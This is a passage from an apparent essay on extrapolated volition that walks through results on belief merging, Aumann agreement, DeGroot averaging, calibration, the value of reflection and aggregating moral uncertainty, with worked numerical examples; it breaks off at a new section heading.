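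The condition can fail even when no finite series of observations could refute either person. Suppose Ann is sure a coin is fair, while Carl is sure it lands heads two times in three. Both give every finite series of tosses some probability, but Ann gives zero probability to a long-run share of two-thirds heads, and Carl gives it a probability of 1. Ann will forecast heads at 1/2 forever and Carl at 2/3. If each had been humble enough to put even 1% on the other's hypothesis, their forecasts would have merged.

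*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging, which leaves little hope of a merging theorem without a condition of this kind. People's beliefs have to overlap enough to begin with, and Bayes' rule does not make them overlap. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* calls for theories of learning that restrict people's initial beliefs, preferably using experiments on how people think. The shared human psychology that Yudkowsky describes might supply such a restriction, but that would be a fact about humans, which mathematics cannot establish.

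Under its Bayesian interpretation, the theorem also concerns only a Bayesian's own beliefs, according to *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023). If Ann assigned probability zero to the series of observations that actually occurs, her certainty that opinions will merge gives no reason to think they will.

The larger problem for extrapolated volition is that the forecasts concern future observations. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) gives the example of someone who tries to work out a coin's bias and denomination from only the results of a series of tosses. The results reveal the bias but never whether the coin is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. Similarly, Ann and Carl might come to agree completely about which arguments philosophers will produce and how many readers each will persuade, but still disagree about whether the unborn count equally.

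### Slight doubt about how to read the evidence

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that people may not avoid this problem even if they know roughly what the arguments they find would look like if the claim were true. In their model, two people see the same endless series of signals and want to know which of two states is true.

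In a version with arguments, Ann expects about 70% of the arguments she finds to favor the unborn if the claim is true, and about 30% if it is false. Carl expects 72% and 28%. If both are completely sure of their figures, any long-run share above half convinces them that the claim is true, even a share such as 55% that both had ruled out. They attribute the mismatch to chance, however many arguments they have read. Acemoglu and colleagues find this unwillingness to question one's model unappealing.

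Now let each of them admit a 0.1% chance that the arguments reveal nothing, in which case any share is as likely as any other. Otherwise, each expects the share to fall within half a percentage point of their own figures. Following the paper's example, Ann starts at 1/3 and Carl at 2/3. Once they have read enough arguments to know the long-run share, their credences are approximately these:

| Share of arguments favoring the unborn | Ann | Carl |
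|---|---|---|
| 72% | 1/3 | 1 |
| 70% | 1 | 2/3 |
| 60% | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 30% | 0 | 2/3 |
| 28% | 1/3 | 0 |

If the share is 70%, Ann sees what she expected and becomes nearly certain. Carl sees a share outside both ranges he expected, decides that the arguments are uninformative, and keeps his original credence. Whatever the share, their final credences differ by at least about 1/3. Ann is 99.9% sure in advance that she will learn the truth and Carl won't, and Carl is equally sure that he will and Ann won't.

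Reducing their doubt does not remove the gap. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for every version of the standard model, some vanishingly small amount of doubt makes both people nearly certain that they will disagree significantly in the long run. The result holds for only some kinds of doubt. In one standard case, people still reach agreement if they consider surprising shares extremely unlikely, with probabilities that fall off as fast as in a normal distribution, but not if the probabilities fall off more slowly, as in the distributions economists use for large fortunes. Nobody knows which pattern describes people's doubts about moral arguments, so the result doesn't show that extrapolated people would disagree.

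It would be strange never to doubt how reliable a source of evidence is. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a university president who must approve a promotion in a field she knows nothing about. The department's chair tells her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Five papers in it would impress her more than three, but 2,000 would make her doubt what the chair had said about the journal. An intellectually humble person who met an endless supply of arguments for one conclusion would likewise wonder whether it reflected the truth or the tastes of the people writing the arguments.

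Humility can produce agreement or prevent it. Willingness to consider another person's hypothesis makes forecasts merge, but doubt about what the evidence means can stop two people from drawing the same conclusion from it. An extrapolated person should have some of both kinds of humility.

The paper also shows that when the doubt is small enough, two people who start far apart come close together and stay close for a long time before they separate again. Early on, they use only coarse information, such as whether most arguments favor the claim, and interpret it in nearly the same way. Later they rely on finer distinctions, such as 70% versus 72%, and interpret them differently. An AI that stopped extrapolating when people agreed might stop in this middle period, and it could not tell from their credences at that point that more reflection would drive them apart.

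### Agreement from a shared starting point

People who start with the same credences have a quicker route to agreement. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considers two people who have the same prior probabilities and have since learned different things. Their present credences in a claim are common knowledge if both people know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Aumann proved that the credences must then be equal. In symbols, let P be the shared prior and let I₁ and I₂ be what each person has learned. If the values

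q₁ = P(A | I₁) and q₂ = P(A | I₂)

are common knowledge, then q₁ = q₂.

Suppose Ann and Carl both start with credence 0.5 in a claim, and each privately reads one argument, independent of the other's. Ann's argument doubles her odds, which takes her to 2/3, and Carl's halves his, which takes him to 1/3. When they announce these credences, each can infer how the other's argument changed the odds and make the same change. Ann halves her odds and Carl doubles his, so both return to 0.5 without telling each other what they read.

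This works because each person can learn something from the other's credence. Extrapolated people would already know much the same facts and arguments, so they would learn little from each other's credences. If Ann and Carl still disagreed after reading everything, they would probably have different priors or interpret the arguments differently, and Aumann's theorem would not apply. The theorem mainly covers disagreements that fuller information would remove anyway.

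Economists usually defend the assumption of a common prior by arguing that learning from enough shared experience should lead people to the same beliefs, whatever they believed at first. Acemoglu and colleagues tested this defense, and their result weakens it.

Ann might decide that her prior is an accident of upbringing and no better than Carl's. Bayes' rule doesn't require her to change it for that reason. To change it on those grounds, she would have to give weight to Carl's opinion itself, as conciliatory views of disagreement recommend.

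### Agreement by averaging

A model introduced by the statistician Morris DeGroot in 1974 shows what happens when people keep deferring to one another. In each round, as Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, explains, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own opinion and those of the people they listen to. The weights never change, and nobody receives new evidence. With x for the list of opinions and W for the table of weights,

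x(next) = W × x(now).

Let Ann start at 0.2 and give 10% of the weight to Carl, and let Carl start at 0.8 and give 30% to Ann. After one round:

- **Ann:** 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26
- **Carl:** 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62

After a second round they are at about 0.30 and 0.51, and the gap keeps shrinking by 40% each time. If a is the weight Ann gives Carl and b the weight Carl gives Ann, both approach

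(b × Ann's start + a × Carl's start) ÷ (a + b) = (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ÷ 0.4 = 0.35.

If they swapped weights, so that Ann gave Carl 30% and Carl gave Ann 10%, they would approach 0.65. The people, starting opinions and arguments are the same in both cases, but the pair ends up rejecting the claim in one and leaning toward it in the other. The consensus depends entirely on the starting opinions and the weights. The two possible Freds who each move a quarter of the way toward the other follow the same model with equal weights, so they meet in the middle.

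Less deferential people have more influence. Carl listens three times as much as Ann does and moves three times as far, from 0.8 to 0.35. If Ann gave him no weight and he kept listening, he would end at 0.2, her original opinion. A designer who used averaging to combine extrapolated people's views would therefore give the most power to those who listened least. The designer could avoid this only by setting the weights, which would mean deciding in advance whose opinions mattered most.

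Excessive deference can also prevent agreement. If Ann and Carl each adopted the other's opinion completely, they would swap 0.2 and 0.8 in every round and never agree.

Course slides from the University of Washington describe a variant of the model in which people average only with those whose opinions are close to their own. If Ann and Carl listened only to people within 0.3 of them, neither would ever move. If a third person, Beth, joined them at 0.5, both could listen to her. With equal weights, Ann would move to 0.35 and Carl to 0.65. They would then be within 0.3 of each other, and all three would reach 0.5 in the next round. Whether two people converge can therefore depend on whether someone else holds an opinion between theirs. This matters for Elga's defense of moral conviction, since people who count only the like-minded as peers behave much like the people in this variant.

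### Whether reasoners may doubt that they will reach the truth

Bayesian reasoners can doubt each particular belief and still be certain that their credences will eventually reach the truth. Convergence theorems show that on many questions they must give zero probability to failing. Belot considers this certainty arrogant because they must hold it even when they would in fact fail in a great many of the cases they consider possible.

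If a process has a finite number of possible outcomes, like a coin toss or a die roll, a reasoner who leaves some probability around every hypothesis about the chances is practically guaranteed to learn them. But Belot reports a result by David Freedman that with infinitely many possible outcomes, most ways of spreading one's probabilities over all the hypotheses lead to the truth only in exceptional cases, although some special ones always succeed. Moral reflection has no fixed list of possible arguments, so the finite case may be a poor guide to it.

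In Belot's main examples, a reasoner sees an endless series of zeros and ones, one at a time, and must judge whether the whole series has some property, such as eventually becoming constant. Fred's reflection can take this form if an AI records each day whether he thinks the unborn count equally and has to judge whether his verdicts will ever stop changing. No finite record settles this, because whatever Fred has said so far, he could still change his mind repeatedly or settle on one answer.

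An open-minded reasoner, in Belot's sense, never makes up its mind for good on a finite record. Whatever it has seen, some continuations would raise its credence that Fred will settle to at least 0.5 and others would lower it below 0.5. Belot shows how to build a series that defeats any such reasoner:

1. Fred gives the same verdict every day until the AI considers it at least as likely as not that he will settle.
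2. He wavers until the AI's credence falls below 0.5.
3. He repeats both steps forever.

The AI never stops changing its mind. Nearly all series have this effect on an open-minded reasoner, by a topological measure of size that doesn't depend on anyone's probabilities. Yet the reasoner must assign these series a combined probability of zero. A reasoner that isn't open-minded would sometimes decide irrevocably on a finite record, and would be wrong about some of the series that begin with that record.

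Elga replied in *Bayesian Humility* (2016) that Belot's argument has no force against Bayesians who reject countable additivity. Under this rule, the probability that one of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their probabilities. For Fred, the chances that he will settle on day 1, day 2 and so on must add up to the chance that he will ever settle. The convergence theorems rely on countable additivity. Without it, an AI could give a probability of 0.5 to Fred's settling someday and zero to his settling on each particular day.

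Suppose this AI also thinks that until Fred settles, if he ever does, his daily verdicts are like tosses of a fair coin. Any finite record of verdicts is then just as likely if he will settle as if he won't, so the AI's probability that he will settle stays at 0.5 forever, and the AI knows in advance that it will. The AI is humble in the sense Belot wanted to allow, but its probability would still be 0.5 after Fred had said yes every day for 1,000 years, which looks more like an inability to learn.

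Gong and colleagues argue in *Ergo* that the credences Elga proposed are deceptive, not modest, meaning that they can converge to certainty in something false. This can happen if the example is changed so that the AI's alternative hypothesis is that Fred never settles and says yes on 90% of days, when in fact he settles on yes. The AI always assumes that the day of settling is still to come, so it gives each further yes a probability of 0.5 if he will settle and 0.9 if he never will. Once Fred has settled, each yes therefore multiplies the AI's odds that he never will by 1.8, and 20 of them multiply those odds by more than 100,000.

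Other critics keep the standard rules and question Belot's idea of modesty. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues argue that his topological standard is self-defeating, because it would itself require extreme credences about matters such as long-run frequencies. They use Blackwell and Dubins's theorem to develop an alternative, on which rival scientific opinions are modest if they respond to new facts in a way that can resolve the dispute. *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) argues instead that most of Belot's worry disappears if people think of learning as based on a very large but finite number of observations.

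The finite reply is convincing for most practical purposes. An AI has to act after a finite amount of reflection, when a Bayesian can still have plenty of doubt. After six arguments, Ann still assigns a probability of about 0.06 to being wrong. But the reply doesn't help designers who need to know whether Fred's answer would change if he reflected for longer, because that depends on what happens after the record ends.

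In Cisewski and colleagues' account of modesty, people should let new information settle their disagreements, which is close to what an extrapolated person needs. This account fits scientific disputes better than moral ones, where people may agree on all the facts and still disagree about what follows from them.

### Calibration when nobody can check the answers

A humble person may have a moral credence of 0.7, but an AI should rely on it only if such credences are well calibrated. Let cᵢ be a person's credence in claim i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The person is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of credence c,

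the average of yᵢ over all claims with cᵢ = c equals c.

Belot describes a less demanding test called high-low calibration. A forecaster gives a probability of snow each day. For the days with forecasts of at least 0.5, the test averages the difference between the forecast and what happened, counting snow as 1 and no snow as 0. It does the same for the days with lower forecasts. The forecaster passes if both averages approach zero in the long run. For example, forecasts of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on four days, three of them snowy, give an average difference of zero. The statistician Philip Dawid proved that every Bayesian forecaster is certain that they will pass. But a forecaster would fail if snow fell exactly on the days when the forecast was below 0.5. Belot uses a similar construction to show that any given forecaster fails on nearly all weather records.

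Both tests need outcomes, but moral claims have no agreed answers, so nobody can fill in the values of yᵢ for Fred's moral credences. Using expert or majority opinion as the outcome would measure how well Fred predicts other people's opinions, which may be mistaken.

Fred's own later judgment is a natural substitute. He could state how likely he is to accept each of 100 moral claims after a year of reading and discussion, and researchers could then check which ones he accepts. This method has several weaknesses, but it at least produces outcomes to compare with his estimates, and it matches what extrapolated volition is meant to predict.

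Fred can accurately predict how his views will change even when the process changing them is bad. If he knows that he will spend the year reading Carlsmith's imaginary novel, which turns its readers into egoists, he can correctly predict that he will become one. His accuracy would be no evidence that the change was an improvement.

The substitute can also reward people for refusing to listen. A common scoring rule for forecasts averages (c − y)², and lower scores are better. If Fred gives each claim a 0.7 chance of acceptance and later accepts 70 of the 100, he averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A dogmatist who predicts with certainty that he will keep all his opinions, and then avoids every opposing argument, scores zero. Researchers could prevent this by giving everyone the same reading and discussions, but their selection might determine what people ended up believing.

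Another version of the test, in which the later judgment is a credence instead of a yes or no, is almost uninformative because of Bayes' rule. A consistent Bayesian's present credence always equals the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Suppose Ann's credence in a claim is 0.2 and she is about to find one argument, which has a 2/3 chance of supporting the claim if it is true and a 1/3 chance if it is false. She assigns a probability of 0.4 to finding a supporting argument, which would raise her credence to 1/3, and 0.6 to finding an opposing one, which would lower it to 1/9. The weighted average is 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 1/9 = 0.2, her present credence. The same would be true for any other starting credence, so a match between Ann's present view and her expected later view is no evidence that her view is sensible.

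The largest weakness is that the substitute requires a later judgment that doesn't change. Suppose that of the 100 claims to which Fred gave a 0.7 chance, he accepts 70 after one year, 40 after two and 65 after three. His forecasts are well calibrated when scored after one year but badly calibrated when scored after two. If his verdicts eventually stop changing, researchers could in principle score him against the final ones, but a finite record can't establish that they will never change again. If his credence settles at 0.7, he never gives the yes or no required to score him. If his verdicts depend on what he reads first, his forecast has a separate score for each reading order.

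Researchers can still score forecasts that specify a date and a procedure, such as whether Fred will accept a claim after a month of discussion with people who disagree. They could measure how well an AI predicts the results of a month's reflection by scoring thousands of such forecasts about real people who then go through the month. To trust the AI's predictions about 1,000 years of reflection, its designers would have to assume that the same methods remain accurate far beyond anything they had checked.

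## Decision theory on when to stop reflecting and how to act while unsure

An AI that has simulated 1,000 years of Fred's reflection still has to decide whether to simulate another thousand. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, treats further thinking as an option with benefits and drawbacks, so a humble person can have a reason to stop before they are certain. If they still give several views some credence when they stop, they need a rule for acting on them.

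### Why free information seldom hurts

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before making a choice. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. According to Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson had found similar arguments decades earlier.

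One of Hosiasson's examples is a photographer who must decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday, where he can work only in fine weather. Suppose the trip is worth 10 if the weather is fine and −6 if it rains, and staying home is worth 0. With a 50% chance of fine weather, going has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2. Now suppose he can first hear a free forecast that is right 80% of the time:

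- **It predicts fine weather:** Going is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 6.8, so he goes.
- **It predicts rain:** Going is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 6 = −2.8, so he stays home and gets 0.

The two forecasts are equally likely, so listening first is worth 3.4 instead of 2. If the forecast were right only 60% of the time, going would be worth 3.6 after a good forecast and 0.4 after a bad one. He would go either way, so listening would be worth 2, the same as not listening, because free information has value only if it might change the choice.

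Good's proof generalizes this comparison. Let A stand for the available acts, E for the possible results of an observation, and EU for expected utility, meaning the average value of an act weighted by probability. Then

Σ P(E) × max EU(A | E) ≥ max Σ P(E) × EU(A | E),

where the sums run over the results and "max" picks the best act. On the left, the person chooses an act for each result. On the right, they choose one act for all results. Someone who can choose separately can always pick the same act every time, so the left side is never smaller.

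The proof assumes that gathering evidence takes no time, money or effort and doesn't affect whether the acts succeed. It also assumes that the person will learn and choose consistently afterward. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false". It can fail just because of how other people react. For instance, a free test showing who will fall ill could leave those people unable to buy insurance.

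*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also fails for some people who hold a range of credences instead of a single one. In the earlier fuel case, burning was worth 4 and saving was worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, because Fred had a credence of 0.5 that the unborn count equally. Suppose an adviser then tells him whether they do, and he thinks the chance that the adviser is right could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. Whichever answer he hears, his credence spreads to a range from 0.1 to 0.9. If he judges each option by the worst case in that range, saving is now worth only 0.1 × 10 = 1, so he burns the fuel, which is still worth 4.

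Fred could predict this before listening, so he has a reason to avoid the adviser. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that under a worst-case rule, free information can have negative value if the person has to act on it, but not if they can commit to ignoring it. So someone who holds wide ranges of credence out of humility and decides by a worst-case rule needs the option of ignoring some advice.

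### The arborist, the baker and the orange

Good's theorem is about learning facts, but much of Fred's uncertainty is about his values. London and Mohseni (2025) prove a similar theorem for uncertainty about values in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*.

In one example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange in the wild, and both claim it. They can divide it or fight over it, and any gain for one looks like a loss for the other. Then they consider what "dividing" could mean. The arborist mainly wants the seeds, to grow more trees, and the baker wants the rind for pastries. If each takes the part they want, both do better than they expected from dividing the orange.

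The theorem has three ingredients:

- **Refinement:** The person splits an act A into two more specific acts that they had not distinguished before, A done in manner B₁ and A done in manner B₂.
- **The reflection principle:** The value they put on A now equals the value they expect to put on it after refining. In symbols, U₀(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂], where u₁ and u₂ are their later values for the two specific acts, q is the later probability of the first one given A, and E is the average over everything they think they might find.
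- **The uncertainty assumption:** They think it possible that u₁ and u₂ will differ.

If A is currently the person's best option, refining it strictly raises the expected value of their best option. Without refining A, they get the weighted average of the values of its two versions. After refining it, they can pick the better version, whose value is never below that average and is above it when the two values differ.

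Suppose the arborist values "divide the orange" at 5. She thinks there is a 50% chance that every way of dividing it is worth 5 to her, and a 50% chance that getting the seeds is worth 9 and getting the rind is worth 1. Her average for dividing is 5 in both cases, as the reflection principle requires. But if she thinks before choosing how to divide it, she expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 9 = 7.

She also needs the baker to agree. London and Mohseni show that when two people bargain, both can expect to gain from refining what they are bargaining over, provided they might turn out to care about different parts of it. The gains are largest when their preferences differ most, since each can then get everything they care about, twice the value of an even split. This is encouraging for extrapolated volition because people can sometimes settle a conflict without converging on the same values. But refining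 wouldn't help if both people wanted the orange for its seeds.

### What the theorem assumes about reflection

Each further refinement raises the expected value, as long as the same conditions hold. If reflection uses no time or other resources, the person never has a reason to stop. Suppose the arborist's best option is worth 5 at first, then 7.5, 8.75 and so on, closing half the remaining distance to 10 each time. Whenever she stops, she could have done better by continuing, but she gets none of the orange if she never stops. An AI could face this problem if it could simulate a year of Fred's thinking in a second using almost no resources.

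Under the reflection principle, a person also can't expect reflection to mislead them. Carlsmith's altruist knows that a certain novel would turn him into an egoist. If he values giving his money away at 8 and expects to value it at 2 after reading, his present value differs from his expected later one, so the theorem gives him no reason to read the book. London and Mohseni model people working out more precisely what they are already committed to, not experiences that transform their preferences. The theorem applies only to people who already trust the process, so it can't show that extrapolation is safe.

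Even the reflection principle doesn't exclude all bad reflection. Suppose both ways of dividing the orange are really worth 5 to the arborist, but whichever one she reads about last seems to be worth 7 and the other 3. Her average stays at 5, so the principle holds, and the theorem implies that she gains 2. This gain is an illusion if there is a fact about what she values. If her values are whatever she concludes, the gain is real but depends on her reading order. To rule out such cases, she would need to trust her later judgment of each specific act, not just the average.

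### Stopping when reflection has a cost

London and Mohseni also consider refinements that each cost the same amount and bring smaller and smaller gains. The best policy is then to keep refining until the expected gain of the next refinement falls below its cost.

The same reasoning applies when a person is deciding between two moral views. Suppose Fred gives one view a credence of 0.7 and its rival 0.3. The right act is worth 10 and the wrong act 0, so acting on the first view now has an expected value of 7. He can instead reflect for a round first, which subtracts 0.5 from the final value and identifies the right view 90% of the time, independently of earlier rounds. Reflecting and then following the result has an expected value of 9 − 0.5 = 8.5, so he should reflect.

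The round has two possible results:

- **It favors the first view.** This has a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Fred's credence in the first view rises to 0.63 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.95, and acting on it is worth about 9.55. Even a perfect answer could add only about 0.45, which is less than another round costs, so he stops and acts.
- **It favors the second view.** This has a probability of 0.34. The second view then has a credence of 0.27 ÷ 0.34, or about 0.79, and acting on it is worth about 7.94. Another round would raise this to 9, a gain of 1.06, so he continues.

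If the second round contradicts the first, Fred is back where he started. If it confirms the second view, his credence in that view reaches 0.97, and he acts on it. The full policy is as follows:

| Leading view | Credence in it | Value of acting now | Gain from one more round | What Fred should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 7.00 | 2.00 | Reflect |
| First | 0.95 | 9.55 | 0 | Act |
| Second | 0.79 | 7.94 | 1.06 | Reflect |
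| Second | 0.97 | 9.72 | 0 | Act |

Fred needs about 1.5 rounds on average and chooses correctly 96% of the time, for an expected value of about 8.86 after costs. Conflicting results raise the value of another round from 1.06 back up to 2, so he has to recalculate after each round.

When Fred acts on the first view, he still thinks there is a 5% chance that it is wrong. He has stopped because more thinking isn't worth the effort, and he would start again if thinking became easier or the stakes rose. Suppose the right act were worth 100 and each round of thinking still used up 0.5 of that value. At 0.95 confidence, one more round could not change his choice, because an unfavorable result would only take him back to 0.7. But planning to take a second round if the first went against him would gain about 2.7 on average, before subtracting about 0.6 for the rounds themselves. *An Approximate Nonmyopic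 Computation for Value of Information* (2013) describes a "myopic" procedure, which values each piece of evidence as if the person would act immediately after seeing it. That procedure would make Fred stop too soon here.

The policy depends heavily on how reliable his reflection is. If a round were right only 70% of the time, a single round would gain him nothing, because even a result favoring the second view would leave him evenly divided. Nobody can measure this reliability directly for moral claims. Someone who only suspends judgment has no credence from which to calculate a gain. If they still want an answer, as Friedman argues, they have a reason to keep reflecting but no way to tell when to stop.

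For an extrapolated person, the main drawbacks of further reflection are probably the delay for actual people and the risk that reflection goes wrong. Each further stage may take Fred farther from wishes his present self could recognize. An AI could count this against further reflection, but its designers would have to decide how much weight to give it.

### Adding up what each view recommends

Fred's example is easy because both views agree on how good it is to be right. Real moral views differ in what they consider to be at stake. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, trace the most influential way of combining them to MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*. It treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. Each view assigns every act a degree of choiceworthiness, which says how good or bad the act is on that view, and

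expected choiceworthiness of an act = Σ (credence in a view × choiceworthiness of the act on that view).

The person then picks the act with the highest total.

Szabo and colleagues use the case of a firefighting robot in a smoke-filled hallway to show how this can go wrong. The robot can see a collapsed person in the room on the right, whom it could save. Four people live in the closed room on the left, and there is a 50% chance that they are home. The robot has time for only one room. Under its utilitarian theory, the left room is the better choice because the robot would save two people there on average. Its deontological theory, which is based on duties, requires it to save the person it can see in danger.

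| | Utilitarian theory (credence 0.99) | Deontological theory (credence 0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, although it is 99% confident in the theory that recommends going left. With these numbers, it follows the deontological theory unless its credence in that theory falls below about 1 in 9,000. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. It is especially awkward for humble people, who are reluctant to dismiss any serious view completely. If someone gives a little credence to many views, at least one of them is likely to imply that the stakes are enormous everywhere, and that view may then determine most of their decisions.

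The calculation also requires a common scale. Dividing the deontological figures by 10,000 would make them −1 and −0.1, and the robot would go left. The theory would still recommend the same room for the same reasons, so its content doesn't seem to fix the right scale. Szabo and colleagues reply that a difference in stakes can't just be normalized away, because some views do treat more as being at stake. They mention the prohibition on torture in international law, which allows no exceptions even to prevent a catastrophe. This reply is fair, but it doesn't explain how to compare a broken duty with a lost life.

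They prove that, by their definition, maximizing expected choiceworthiness is as vulnerable to fanaticism as a rule can be, and they propose two alternatives. One leaves out the most extreme evaluations before averaging. The other ranks acts by their median evaluation, weighted by credence, and they prove that it isn't fanatical at all. In the robot's case, the median is the utilitarian figure, so the robot goes left. But a median can give too little weight to extreme evaluations. If Fred gave one view 0.51 and another 0.49, he would always follow the first, even if the act it favored was only slightly better on that view and disastrous on the other. Both alternatives still need the common scale.

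### Letting the views bargain

A moral parliament replaces the calculation with negotiation. In Nick Bostrom's version, as Arbital describes it, a view can use much of its limited influence on a single decision that is very important by its standards. The deontological theory might prevail in a few decisions about rescues and give up its influence over most other matters. This limits fanaticism, because a view with 1% credence runs out of influence if every decision is urgent by its standards.

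If the delegates fail to agree in Bostrom's original proposal, one of them becomes dictator at random, with a probability equal to their share of the seats. This is the fallback that the spiteful 1% in Yudkowsky's 2023 note could exploit. Suppose a good future is worth 1 to each member of the other 99%, a terrible one is worth −100, and a future in which they get nothing is worth 0. If talks fail, the majority expects

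0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

This is worse than getting nothing, so the majority would rather hand over all the resources than let the talks fail. The spiteful 1% would not need to bluff, because they would carry out the threat if they won the lottery. Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough to reject the random dictator.

The same problem could arise within one person. If Fred gave 1% credence to a view that treated other people's happiness as bad, its delegate could use threats to extract concessions from the rest of his parliament. Designers could remove this threat by instead leaving things as they are when talks fail, but the delegate of any view that liked the present state of the world could then refuse to negotiate. A fallback that no delegate can exploit would be hard to find, and choosing a fallback requires judging which views deserve protection.

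### Looking for options that every view accepts

Sometimes Fred can avoid weighing his views against each other by finding an act that is best on all of them. London and Mohseni apply refinement to this problem. Suppose a doctor values both honesty and compassion, and seems to have a choice between telling a patient bad news and telling a comforting lie. She looks more closely at "tell the truth" and distinguishes reading out the test results from sitting down with the patient and his family and explaining what she can still do. The second might be kinder than the lie as well as more honest. If so, she doesn't need to decide how to trade honesty against compassion.

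They prove that refinement has some chance of revealing an act that is best on every value if the person's expectations already leave room for one. This conclusion adds little to the condition, since anyone who gives some probability to finding such an act already believes they have some chance of finding it. The theorem doesn't establish how often such acts exist. Still, an AI might be much better than people at inventing them, and searching for one is a sensible first step. In the fuel example, it might find another way to power the living, so that they would lose nothing if the fuel were saved.

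When no act is best on every view, an AI could look for one that is tolerable on every view. Any single view could then rule out an act, so one very strict view could rule out every act. Designers could have the AI ignore views below some minimum credence, but it would then ignore a serious moral concern if Fred's credence in it were just under the minimum.

### Reversible options and the cost of waiting

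Some acts are easier to correct later than others. For example, saving fuel leaves the option of burning it later, while burning it is permanent. If Fred expects to learn more, this difference can matter more than which view he currently favors.

Suppose his credence that the unborn count equally is only 0.3. Saving the fuel permanently is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, so if he had to decide once and for all, he would burn it for 4. Now suppose that a year of reflection would settle the question. He could save the fuel for a year, keep it if the unborn count equally, and burn it if they don't. If the year's delay reduces the value of burning by *d*, this plan is worth

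0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (4 − *d*) = 5.8 − 0.7*d*.

If delay does no harm, waiting is worth 5.8, and Fred should save the fuel for now even though he thinks the case for saving it is probably mistaken. This is a good argument for leaving options open, as CEV is meant to do. But waiting is no longer better once the harm from delay, *d*, exceeds about 2.6, as it might if people need the fuel to get through the winter.

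Waiting also helps only if reflection might change the decision. If an AI can predict that Fred will still be at 0.3 next year, the only effect of waiting is that the living lose *d*. The AI therefore needs to estimate how likely reflection is to produce an answer, and how soon.

It is also not always clear which option is reversible. If the living go cold while Fred thinks, some of them may die, and nobody can undo that either. Nor can anyone undo a species' extinction or a missed childhood. Whether waiting is the cautious choice therefore depends partly on which losses a person considers permanent, and Fred's views may differ on that too.

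### Uncertainty about how to handle uncertainty

Fred could maximize expected choiceworthiness, use a median, or set up a parliament. If he is unsure which is right, he seems to need another rule for choosing among them. He could be unsure about that rule too, and so on. A humble person can't easily stop this regress by declaring one level certain.

The regress need not stop Fred from reaching an answer, because the levels can settle down. Suppose an act has a 50% chance of being worth 1 and a 50% chance of being worth 0. Fred divides his credence equally between two rules. One takes the average. The other is more cautious and takes the value halfway between the average and the worst case. The rules value the act at 0.5 and 0.25. To handle this disagreement, Fred applies the same two rules to those figures. Their average is 0.375, and the cautious rule gives the midpoint between 0.375 and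 0.25. Repeating this brings the rules together:

| Level | Averaging rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.328 |
| 4 | 0.336 | 0.332 |

Both approach 1/3. Fred never becomes certain of either rule, but he can treat the act as worth 1/3 and compare it with his other options. Mathematicians call a value like this a fixed point, because applying the rules again doesn't change it.

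The levels can be proved to always settle in this way if several conditions hold. Fred must consider only a finite number of rules, use the same ones at every level, and put all their values on one scale. Each rule must assign a value to every act, and a small change in the figures it starts from must produce only a small change in its answer. Each rule must also compromise, meaning that when the figures below it disagree, its answer falls strictly between the lowest and the highest.

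The last condition excludes some familiar rules. A worst-case rule always picks the lowest figure, and even a small credence in it can eventually determine the result. Suppose an act has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0. Fred gives 99% credence to averaging and 1% to the worst-case rule. At the first level, the averaging rule values the act at 0.99. Each further level multiplies that figure by 0.99, while the worst-case figure stays at 0. After about 900 levels, both rules value the act at less than a guaranteed 0.0001. This is fanaticism again, among decision rules instead of moral views. If Fred also gives some credence to a best-case rule, its figure stays at 1 while the worst-case figure stays at 0, so the rules never converge on one value.

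The result therefore helps people who are uncertain only among moderate rules. A very humble person might be unwilling to exclude stubborn rules, and then more humility makes it harder to reach an answer.

Tarsney (2024), in *Metanormative regress*, ends the regress differently. He argues that one rule for handling moral uncertainty, the enkratic principle, applies to everyone, whatever they believe about it, just as a speed limit applies to drivers who doubt it. The principle is roughly that people should act in line with their own beliefs about what they have reason to do. On this account, Fred doesn't have to be certain of anything before he acts, including the principle itself.

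An AI needs something similar, because its program has to stop at some rule even if no one is sure of it. Its designers could choose a rule that compromises between views, let people's extrapolated wishes replace it later, and record how much each decision depended on it. But until those wishes replaced it, the designers' rule would govern every decision on which Fred's views conflicted, including whether to keep waiting for him to make up his mind.

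## Experiments and surveys on what reflection does to moral views

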